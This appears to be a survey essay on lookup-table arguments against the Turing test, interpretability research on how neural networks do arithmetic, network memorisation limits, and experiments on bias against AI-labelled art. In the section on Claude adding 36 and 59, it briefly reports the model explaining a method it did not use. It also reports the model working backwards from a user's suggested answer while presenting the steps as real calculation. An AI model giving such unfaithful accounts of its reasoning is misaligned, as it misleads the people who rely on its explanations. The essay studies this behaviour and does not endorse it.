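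He supports the third step with a multiplication method discovered in 1962. To multiply two n-digit numbers, the school method takes on the order of n² operations, and the newer one takes about n^1.585. For thousand-digit numbers, that is on the order of a million operations with the school method and roughly 57,000 with the newer one. The newer method looks quite unlike the one pupils learn, but it is clearly multiplication.

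The first step is solid, but Levesque claims the other two without proving them. The third depends partly on what we count as addition. It is easy to accept because a method for adding only has to give the right sum for any list.

### From addition to Chinese

Levesque applies the result to Chinese by noting that unrestricted conversation is far more complex than a twelve-digit reply to one page of numbers. If nobody can fake the sums, he asks, why should we think that anyone could fake the conversation? He admits that we can "only wave our hands" about what a book for Chinese would be like, so his argument shifts the burden of proof to Searle but doesn't show that the man in the room would learn Chinese.

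The comparison works well against a giant phrasebook, but Searle's rules could be any program, including a compact one. Levesque also accepts that someone who has learned Book B may never have heard of addition or realised that the marks stand for numbers. He says this person can add without knowing it, just as Bob may speak Alice's first language without knowing it is hers.

Searle could agree that the man in his room is similarly skilled with Chinese marks, but say he still doesn't know what they stand for. Handling digits correctly may be all there is to knowing how to add, but Searle holds that understanding a language also requires knowing what its symbols stand for, and the Summation Room does not test that. Levesque's argument is therefore much more damaging to Block's machine than to the Chinese Room.

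### Exposing a table by asking questions

Block considers a defender of the results view who tries to exclude Block's machine by redefining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids the exponential explosion. Block answers that the defender has then accepted the method view, because the new definition makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine. He adds that our own brains may just postpone the explosion for long enough, rather than avoid it altogether.

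In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Shieber (2007) accepts that a table is conceivable and that the new condition is about the machine's insides. But he argues that conversation can reveal whether a machine meets it. He borrows from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which one party questions another until the chance that the second is bluffing becomes negligible.

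Suppose we throw darts at random at a board that is partly red, and three-quarters of them land on red. If less than half of the board is red, this could easily happen by luck with four darts, but almost certainly not with a thousand. Shieber applies the same reasoning to the judge's questions. Say that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible series of remarks. If a machine lacks this capacity, the probability that it will reply sensibly to more than three-quarters of k series chosen at random is less than e^(−k/16). For 100 series this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷.

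A machine that knew the questions in advance could store just those answers. One that doesn't know them has to be ready for a large share of all the possible questions, and a table would need a separate entry for each. Shieber calculates how soon the universe would run out of room:

- He assumes that every volume of space with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres can store one bit, which gives the universe about 10¹⁸⁴ bits. He rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰.
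- English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of likely texts.
- After about 670 characters, or 140 words, there are more likely texts than bits in the universe.

At a normal speaking rate, 140 words take less than a minute. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would rise only to about 800 words, or four minutes. Shieber also rejects Block's suggestion about endlessly divisible matter because, according to work on quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, whatever the matter inside is made of.

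The machine must also fetch each reply in time, and a signal would take billions of years to cross a store as big as the universe. In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates that this delay lowers the limit on the test's length from 36.6 seconds to about 27. With a store one mile in radius that holds a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds. Shieber concludes that a test this short would not be a Turing test.

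The calculation is convincing for tables that have to cover every possible question, but real judges don't choose their questions at random. A fairly small table can do well if judges mostly ask what its makers expected. Shieber notes that an impressive transcript proves little to later readers, because the judge may have kept to subjects the machine was known to handle. The calculation also doesn't rule out a machine that secretly passes the questions to a person, as Block's Jones did with his two grandmasters.

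### Whether conversation has a Book B

Levesque could contrast Book A with Book B because everyone knows a short method for addition. Aaronson (2011) considers the possibility that no such method exists for conversation in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*.

Aaronson first uses the table against Lucas and Penrose. Suppose that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one can judge the other's mind. A table listing every possible exchange up to that length, with the next reply for each, would be absurdly large but finite. A program with enough memory could therefore give those replies, so computability theory, which studies what programs can do with unlimited time and memory, cannot show that a computer must fail the Turing test. Penrose had objected that a computer might give the right answers by chance, without any understanding. Aaronson replies that Penrose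 thereby gives up the claim that computers would fail a test and returns to the question of what is inside them.

Aaronson thinks Penrose could have made a better argument from the lookup table's size, by speculating that every program that passes the Turing test needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. No program could then do much better than the table, and no computer in the universe could imitate a person for long. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this speculation. He also thinks nobody could prove it at present, since mathematicians can't even prove that NP-hard problems lack efficient solutions. Anyone who thinks the brain is itself an efficient computer, with its roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, has a reason to think the speculation is false.

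Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with raising another possibility, that an efficient program exists but would take exponential resources to find. Van Rooij and colleagues later made a similar claim about learning from human data.

Progress since 2011 has made the speculation less plausible. In the five-minute tests that Jones and Bergen reported in 2025, judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human. By Shieber's figures, a lookup table as large as the universe would cover less than a minute of conversation, and GPT-4.5 runs on ordinary data-centre hardware, so it can't be working from a complete table. But five minutes is too short to show how the necessary resources grow over much longer conversations, and these judges didn't choose their questions at random either.

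### A table as an optimised program

McDermott also questions whether Block's table would be unintelligent if it did exist. If cognitive scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind well enough to converse, another program could automatically replace its calculations with stored results until only a table remained. Nobody would have to think up the conversations, and the table would be an optimised version of the original program. McDermott argues that if we would call the original intelligent, we can't simply assume that the optimised version isn't. It might be just as intelligent but run for only an hour. He thinks people dismiss the table too quickly because they look at the trivial lookup routine and ignore the table as a whole.

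Levesque's books illustrate the difficulty. He counts Books B, D and C as addition, and we can get from each to the next just by enlarging the table. Enlarging it once more, to a table of whole lists, gives Book A, which he doesn't count. He draws the line where we could no longer extend the method to longer lists, but someone else might draw it elsewhere.

*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) takes a view closer to Block's. It calls a program that consists of a huge lookup table a kind of cheating, because the code already contains the real computation and the program only has to find the right entry. This seems correct about what happens when a question is answered. If thinking means reaching an answer through steps that bear on it, then whatever filled in Book A did the adding, not the person who turns to the right page. McDermott is right that a great deal of thinking,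 or something equivalent, might have gone into the table, but Block can accept this because he always credited the machine's puns to its programmers.

### What has to do the rest

The size argument shows that no machine that fits in the universe could hold a long, unrestricted conversation, or add any list of twenty ten-digit numbers, just by reading out stored answers. A machine that can do either must work out some of its answers.

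Working something out does not always require understanding. ELIZA avoided the combinatorial explosion by using templates that ignored most of what people typed. A more serious example is Block's imaginary computer, which imitates you by calculating the movements of all your particles. Block is inclined to call it unintelligent. It could imitate you for a year as easily as for an hour, because it would keep solving the same equations. It therefore avoids the explosion and might pass any conversational test. Shieber says that he has answered only the objection about tables, and that some other argument against the Turing test might still succeed.

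The size argument also doesn't show how much a program relies on stored answers. A conversational program might combine recall with working things out, as a pupil does in long multiplication, or it might store answers to the thousand most common questions and guess at the rest. Both programs would be far too small to be complete lookup tables, so we would have to test them on uncommon questions or look inside them to tell them apart.

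## What trained networks do when they answer

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read its parameters, but finding out what they do is much harder. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that it doesn't understand how its models do most of the things they do. Researchers have made the most progress with arithmetic, because they already know the right answers and several methods of reaching them.

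### How researchers trace a computation

A network turns a question into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each made up of many units called neurons. A neuron takes in numbers from earlier layers and outputs a single number, which may be high for some questions and low for others. At the end, the network gives every possible next token a score and usually answers with the highest-scoring one.

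Researchers often begin by looking for patterns in a model's activity. They might give the model every sum from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, record one neuron, and find that it is active only when the answer ends in 5. This doesn't prove that the model uses the neuron to add. The neuron could track the answer without affecting it, just as a thermometer on the wall tracks a room's temperature without affecting the heating.

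Researchers find out what a part of a network contributes to an answer by altering that part. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave a model problems such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". They saved the activity from the second problem, ran the model on the first, and replaced the activity of a single part with the saved version. If the score for 158 falls and the score for 38 rises, that part matters to the calculation. Researchers can also switch a part off by fixing its output at zero or at its average. A good account of the network's method should predict which answers this will make wrong.

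### A network that changed its method

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used this approach on a small network trained to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing.

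The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose suddenly to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network adds by rotation. We can picture its method as a pointer on a dial marked from 0 to 112:

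1. The network represents each of the two numbers, a and b, as a rotation of that many steps.
2. It combines the rotations, which moves the pointer a + b steps. A pointer that passes a full turn starts again, so this gives the remainder automatically.
3. For each possible answer c, it turns the pointer back c steps. Only the right answer brings the pointer back to the start.

The network stores each rotation as a sine and a cosine, and combines them using a formula from school trigonometry:

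cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The score for an answer c depends on cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle of one step. This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single dial with 113 small steps would distinguish answers poorly, because an answer off by one would still score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network uses five dials, on which one step moves the pointer 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn. The right answer scores 1 on each dial, while an answer that is one too high scores about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If the dials counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and the wrong one about −2.

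The network performed worse when the researchers removed any of the five dials from its output, but its error fell by 70 per cent when they kept only those five. The rest of the output seems to have been mostly left over from an earlier method.

They also traced how the method developed, by measuring throughout training how well the network did with only the five dials and how well it did without them. For about 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the rotation method, although its results on unseen pairs hardly improved. It then lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. The training procedure steadily pushed the parameters to be smaller, and the rotation method needs smaller parameters than memorisation does. Without this pressure or something like it, the sharp rise in accuracy never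 happened.

The network gave the same right answers to the training pairs at pass 1,400 and at pass 14,000, but it used different methods. This is a small real example of Block's claim that different processing can produce the same answers. It also supports the reply that more questions would reveal the difference, since the two versions disagreed on most of the other 8,939 pairs. But at pass 9,000, a tester who saw only the answers would have found little except memorisation, even though the general method was already in place and still partly hidden by the old one.

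Other small networks have learned general methods. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), a few patterns of the same rotating kind were again both sufficient and necessary for modular addition. The network in *Assign and Add* (2026) used the same circuit, a group of parts that work together, whether a problem contained numbers or letters standing for them. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) took a network that could add six-digit numbers, copied it into a larger network, and trained the larger network mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

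However, networks trained on the same task can use different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for modular addition, though it argues that these circuits share an abstract method.

### Rules of thumb in language models

The large language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied learned arithmetic from general text, without being trained specifically for it, and they seem to do it less tidily. The researchers examined four models, and described Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, in most detail. They found a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of that model's performance on simple arithmetic. For each operation, the circuit needed only about 200 neurons, roughly 1.5 per cent of the total, in each of the later layers.

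Most of these neurons follow a simple rule about the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. The researchers could match 91 per cent of the most important neurons to such a rule.

Together, the rules can determine an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose one favours results from 150 to 180, another favours those from 140 to 165, and a third favours those ending in 8. The only result that all three favour is 158.

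To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one type of rule. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, and it usually fell less on other problems. The damage was only partial, as we would expect if the remaining rules still favoured the right answer. When the model made mistakes with no neurons switched off, several rules still applied, but together they did less to raise the score of the right answer.

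Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor use a robust algorithm. By "algorithm" they mean a single general procedure, but adding up the effects of thousands of fixed rules is also an algorithm in the ordinary sense. They acknowledge that they chose which types of rule to look for, and that their results might not apply to every model. Llama 3 8B treats any number up to 1,000 as one token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that the school method needs.

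### Rotation again

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and reached a different conclusion. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98 per cent.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number partly by its position on a line, which gives its rough size, and partly by its positions on four circles, which work like dials. The dials complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, respectively. For 37, the 10-number dial is at 7 and the 2-number dial is at "odd". The researchers call the whole pattern a helix, the shape made by combining a line with a circle.

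This description of a number needs nine values, one for the line and two for each dial. When the researchers replaced GPT-J's own representation of a number with those nine values, the replacement had nearly the same effect on its answer as the original. GPT-J first copies the two numbers to the end of the problem. Some middle layers then turn the two helices into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that language models add by rotation, as the network trained on modular addition does. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two rotations, and they accept that a model may use other methods alongside rotation.

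The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active when the answer ends in 8 follows a rule of thumb, and it may do so by reading the dial of 10. Nikankin and colleagues agree that models use repeating patterns of this kind, but think these patterns are only part of the mechanism. The remaining dispute is over whether all the parts form one method. The rotation method would get every sum right if carried out exactly. GPT-J gets about one in five wrong, so at best it carries out the method imprecisely.

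An orderly method can also look like a jumble to someone looking for the wrong pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that small networks multiply modulo a prime by converting multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. Researchers had thought the method was complicated, but it looks that way only when analysed with a tool suited to addition. For example, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 3³ leaves a remainder of 6. To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 12.

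More recent work has not settled the question for large models. The small multiplication network in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) represents the carried digit explicitly. According to the paper, this does not conflict with the findings about rules of thumb, since nothing in a language model's general training data forces it to learn systematic carrying. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic.

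### How Claude added 36 and 59

Most of these models were small or experimental. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such a model often have several unrelated functions, so the researchers built a substitute model from 30 million simpler units called "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing. They used the substitute to trace which features influenced an answer, then altered the corresponding activity in the real model to see whether the answer changed as expected.

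To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum. The other computes the last digit exactly, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. This feature works like an entry in a stored table of single-digit sums.

Together, the paths can give the answer without carrying. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the sum to the nineties, the answer must be 95. The estimate has to be accurate enough to rule out 85, as carrying does in the school method.

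*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that do similar work. Some track the last digit of the sum, and others track the tens digit. So the pattern is not unique to Claude or to the substitute that Anthropic's researchers built.

The stored entry for 6 and 9 is also more general than an entry in a printed table. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in text that contained no written sum, including a case where the model had to predict a journal's publication year from its volume number. A pupil who has learned that 6 + 9 = 15 can likewise use that fact in any problem that needs it. But it is not obvious how to extend the model's method, a rough estimate plus a last digit, to ten-digit numbers, whereas the instructions in Levesque's pamphlet extend to them easily.

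The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This correctly describes the school method, but the researchers had found a different method inside the model. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to add by getting better at predicting answers.

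This limits what Turing's oral examination can show. The model's reply is good evidence that it can describe the school method, but poor evidence that it used that method for this sum. Follow-up questions could test whether it can apply the method. Similarly, a bad explanation would not prove that the model had guessed.

Steps that a model writes before it answers are different, because they become part of the text from which it produces the answer, but they can still mislead. In another of the paper's examples, a user asked for help with a difficult calculation and suggested that the result was 4. The last step was to multiply by 5. The model worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8 for the step before, but wrote it as though it had done the calculation.

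Claude also combines methods outside arithmetic. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers Austin. It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both. When they replaced the activity representing Texas with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento, so the intermediate step does affect the answer. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active.

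The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the cases that worked. Even in those, they think they captured only a small fraction of what happened inside the model. Companies have also released much more capable models since.

### How much a network can store

How much a network can memorise depends on its size. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training networks on random sequences of tokens. A random sequence contains no pattern to learn, so a network can predict it better than chance only by memorising some of it.

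Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was one of 2,048 possibilities. Writing down one token takes 11 bits, so a whole sequence takes 704. Someone who has the trained network can use its predictions to write the sequence in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount the network has stored. If the network gives each correct token a probability of one half, for example, each token takes 1 bit and the sequence takes 64, so the network has stored the other 640.

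The researchers trained networks of different sizes on more and more sequences. The total information they stored rose at first, then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences.

This is a lower bound because training may not find the most efficient way to store things. The networks in this experiment had at most about 20 million parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 in an experiment with random labels. These differences hardly affect a comparison with a lookup table.

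Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters had to store every sum of two ten-digit numbers:

- There are 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ pairs, counting numbers that begin with zeros.
- A sum can be almost 20 billion, which takes 35 bits to write down, so the table needs 3.5 × 10²¹ bits.
- At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 3.6 × 10¹² bits.

The model is about a billion times too small to store the table. Storing pairs such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one entry would only halve the table. Even if the model stored nothing else, it would have room for only about 100 billion sums, and the chance that a randomly chosen problem was among them would be one in a billion. A model of this size that reliably adds such numbers without tools must therefore be computing most of the answers.

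The same calculation can't show whether a network works out 36 + 59 or looks it up in a memorized table. A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries and needs about 80,000 bits, which would fit into some 22,000 parameters. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, more than enough to store the whole table, so researchers had to examine its internal computations to find out that it does something else.

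Language models can't store most of their training text either. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, could store only about 0.002 bits per token. When they trained networks on real text, the networks memorised individual passages until they were nearly full and then began to do better on new text. The researchers suggest that a full network has to save space by using what its examples have in common.

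### Reciting the training text

A model may still recite a small part of its training text word for word. Morris and colleagues tested this by giving networks the first 32 tokens of a 64-token passage and checking whether they produced the rest. Networks trained on very few passages could complete all of them. As the training set grew, the share they completed fell until it was almost the same as for passages they had never seen.

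A model can complete a passage correctly without having memorised it. Some passages, such as a list of consecutive numbers, are easy to predict, and a model might complete a sum from its training text by calculating the answer. To show that a model has memorised a passage, we need evidence that it does better on that passage than it would have done if it had not been trained on it.

Morris and colleagues had removed repeated passages from their data, though, and text on the internet contains many. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data, meaning that it would continue a passage exactly when given the beginning. They also found that models were much more likely to reproduce passages that occurred many times. So GPT-J, which uses rotations to add, can also reproduce some of its training text, much as a person who can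 do long multiplication may also know a poem by heart.

### What the mixture means for the three views

The networks in these studies combine stored facts, partial rules and general procedures, in proportions that depend on the model, the task and the stage of training. In general they do more than memorise, but a particular answer can come from memory alone, and a model that has a general method may not always use it.

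The findings give mixed support to the view that no algorithm can match people. The modular-addition network is another counterexample to Lovelace's claim, since nobody taught it to use rotations. But rules of thumb that work on most sums but not all could cause the kind of widespread errors that van Rooij and colleagues predict. The findings have no bearing on the Gödel argument.

On the results view, the mixture doesn't matter in itself. A model that adds correctly can add, whether it carries digits or combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. Supporters of this view can still use the research, because knowing a model's rules helps them choose questions it may get wrong. For example, someone testing a model that uses the second method might look for answers that are off by exactly ten.

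The research is more relevant to the method view, because these models clearly differ from Block's conversation machine. They break problems into parts, work on the parts, and use the same part in different problems. It is hard to say whether this counts as the "richness" he asked for, since a large collection of rules of thumb is somewhere between his lookup table and the general principles he had in mind. No such finding would change Searle's view.

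Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that the mixture calls for a different idea of understanding. We usually expect a person who can explain something to be able to apply it and notice mistakes, and we are mostly right. Queloz and Beckmann think it is risky to expect the same of language models, because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. A good answer may come from several unreliable shortcuts. Claude's account of 36 + 59, for example, could easily mislead someone into thinking that the model carries digits. A model may also answer badly even though it contains a sound procedure, because other mechanisms outweigh it, as in the modular-addition network at pass 9,000.

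Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands something to the extent that it has sound mechanisms for it, uses them when they are needed, and bases its answer on them. They defend this against people who say that only the output matters. Suppose a doctor asks a model about a puzzling case. The model's score of 95 per cent on a medical test doesn't show whether this particular answer is correct, and because the case is unusual, she can't easily tell which earlier cases resemble it. She needs to know whether the model is following the causes of the disease or matching surface details. A critic who prefers the term "pattern-matching" would still have to separate the trustworthy kind from the rest, and Queloz and Beckmann argue that this reintroduces understanding under another name.

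Their argument gives the doctor a good reason to care about the method but no way to find it out. Researchers needed months of work to explain how models add two-digit numbers, and they still disagree about the details. For a medical diagnosis, she will usually have to do what Turing's examiner does, changing the facts of the case and checking whether the answers change as they should.

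## Whether people mark down the method or the machine

Learning that a machine wrote a poem is different from learning how the machine wrote it, though people often learn both at once. Mays attributed the AI effect to the word "machine" itself, which researchers can test just by labeling a poem as machine-written. Turing attributed it to knowing the method, so testing his view requires explaining to readers how the machine wrote the poem.

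### The same work under different labels

To isolate the effect of a label, researchers give everyone the same work and vary only what they say about its maker. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) had 696 people rate poems, some by well-known poets and some by ChatGPT. They told one group that people had written the poems, told another that AI had, and told a third nothing. Readers gave the poems lower ratings when they believed AI had written them, whether or not it had. Yet readers without a label tended to prefer the AI poems, and Porter and Machery suspect this was because those poems were easier to understand. The study's main weakness is that most of these readers had little experience of poetry, and experts might react differently.

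The largest set of experiments, on stories and poems, is reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* by Raj, Berg and Seamans. It comprises 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research, gives the effect as d = 0.24, or a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation between the average ratings under the human and AI labels. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen reader who saw the human label would give a higher rating than one who saw the AI label about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if labels made no difference.

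Most of the texts were by ChatGPT, but the AI label also made prize-winning stories by human authors less appealing in a test with 1,572 readers, so the penalty did not depend on mediocre writing. It also stayed much the same when the researchers asked readers to judge coherence and objective quality instead of artistry. The main weakness is that paid online participants read one short piece they had not chosen, which is not how people usually read fiction.

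Labels also affect how people receive sympathy. Rubin and colleagues (2025) showed people AI-written replies to emotional experiences and said that a human had written some of them. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reports that, across nine studies with 6,282 participants, identical replies seemed more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human. According to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, even the human-labelled replies seemed less empathetic when recipients suspected that the writer had used AI to edit them. These were written exchanges in an experiment, so the effect might be different in a long relationship with a doctor or therapist.

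For visual art, De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled the results of many experiments. He sorted them by what people had judged:

- The AI label had a moderate negative effect on judgements of meaning and skill (26 studies, 49 comparisons).
- It had a small negative effect on feelings and preferences, such as finding a picture beautiful (27 studies, 94 comparisons).
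- It also had a small negative effect on how people judged basic visual features such as colour and shape (6 studies, 16 comparisons).

The results varied a lot between studies, and many of the experiments presented AI as an artist working on its own. De Rooij told Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, that this portrayal does not reflect how artists use the technology and may provoke stronger reactions than people would have in real life.

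In an experiment, Wu and Holmes used four pieces of music by people and four by a program called AIVA. They labelled each piece "Composer: Human" for some listeners and "Composer: AI" for others. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports that listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories when they saw the AI label, whether a person or AIVA had composed the piece. Because the experiment used only eight pieces, the result could depend partly on which ones the researchers chose.

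These experiments show that a label can lower ratings without any change in the work, as Mays's explanation predicts. But readers may also use the label to guess at the method, so the experiments don't establish that people object only to the maker.

### Where the penalty shrinks or reverses

In De Rooij's analysis, the bias against AI art was weaker among younger people than older people, and weaker in laboratory and gallery experiments than in online ones. He told Dolan that the bias nearly disappeared in some settings. He compares it to early anxieties about photography and thinks it may be temporary.

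A study that asks people to rate works one at a time may find no difference between human and AI art, even if its participants would choose the human work over the AI one. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) found that people tended to favour human art when they had to choose between works, but that ratings of single works did not reliably reveal this preference.

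People can prefer an AI's reply even when they know an AI wrote it. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments in which 556 people rated replies to personal experiences. Some replies came from AI and others from people, including trained crisis responders. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when they knew who had written which. This is compatible with Rubin's result, because Rubin's participants judged identical replies and these participants judged different ones, so the label could have lowered the AI replies' ratings and still left them above the human replies. The participants were also reading about other people's experiences, and someone in distress might care more about who is answering.

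People's choices can also differ from their ratings. The title *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* states the paper's main finding. The choice and the rating would be inconsistent only if people wanted nothing more than a good reply.

People sometimes prefer the machine. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) gave people identical numerical advice and told them that it came from either an algorithm or other people. In estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph, for example, people moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. Most of the questions had numerical answers, which people may already expect computers to be good at, so we can't conclude much about poems from this finding.

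ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes a study in which an AI label lowered trust in accurate posts about science but raised it in inaccurate ones. This result is hard to explain if people simply mark down anything a machine produces. It might not hold elsewhere, though, because the researchers used text from a Chinese platform and removed likes and reposts.

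### What a label suggests about effort

Readers may infer from an AI label that nobody worked hard on the text. Justin Kruger and colleagues (2004) tested whether effort affects how people judge human work. They gave people a poem and said the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. People who heard the longer time rated the poem higher and thought a magazine should pay more for it. In another experiment, everyone saw the same two paintings, but the researchers switched which one they said had taken 4 hours and which 26. People tended to prefer whichever they were told had taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on effort about as much as everyone else.

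Kruger and colleagues then showed people pictures of medieval armour and told them a smith had made it in either 15 or 110 hours. The claimed hours mattered more when the picture was blurry, as we would expect if people use effort to guess at quality they can't see.

The effect is less dependable than the original experiments suggest. FORRT's *The effort heuristic* reports that Ziano and colleagues (2023) repeated the first two experiments. The result for the paintings replicated, but the poem experiment failed on one online platform and gave mixed results on another. The inference also depends on what people believe about art. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) presented some people with the idea that good art takes effort and others with the idea that it takes talent, and their inferences from effort changed accordingly. In *The effort heuristic in little-c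 evaluations*, undergraduates even rated everyday drawings by ordinary people as less creative when they believed more effort had gone into them.

Perceived effort probably explains part of the AI penalty. According to a summary by Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) found that AI labels on social media reduced engagement. Users felt less connected to the creators and thought they had made less effort, and engagement fell less when there were signs of greater effort. Raj and colleagues also measured perceived effort in some of their experiments, but found that perceived authenticity accounted for the penalty most consistently. Once they allowed for how authentic a text seemed, the label no longer had a significant negative effect. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who dislikes a story for another reason may also call it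 inauthentic.

In another condition of the experiment with prize-winning stories, some readers learned that a person had written the story using an AI model. This lowered its appeal by 0.390 points, almost the same as when they were told that AI had written it alone (0.393). If readers wanted only a human author, the person's involvement should have reduced the loss. They seem to have objected to any use of AI in the writing. But the label didn't say how much the person had contributed, so some readers may have assumed that the person did very little.

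### People who know more about AI

If explaining machines makes them less impressive, people who know more about AI should be less impressed by it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions and asked how willing they were to use it. Across seven studies, those who knew more were usually less willing. When the researchers asked 301 online participants what they expected, 64 per cent thought people who knew more would be keener.

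In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, people who scored better on knowledge of AI had a weaker preference for AI over a human on five tasks, with a correlation of about −0.32. They also saw AI as less magical, which partly explained this. Tully and colleagues compare the effect to learning how a magic trick works. Somebody who knows little about AI may assume that a program needs a sense of humour to predict how funny a joke is, whereas somebody who knows more can see how it might do this by matching patterns.

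But in a study of 1,000 people, those who knew more found AI less magical (a correlation of about −0.21) and felt less awe, yet rated it as *more* capable (about +0.15). Weizenbaum's remark that a program's "magic crumbles away" therefore fits part of the evidence, as long as "magic" doesn't mean people's whole estimate of the machine. The link between knowledge and general interest in AI products was also much weaker in this study, at about −0.07.

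The pattern reversed for some tasks. Another 1,006 people considered either tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities (such as emotions or a sense of humour) or tasks that need qualities people and machines share (such as logic). Each additional correct answer on the test was associated with a preference for AI that was 0.12 points lower for the human-seeming tasks and 0.08 points higher for the others. Knowing more about AI does not seem to produce a general bias against machines.

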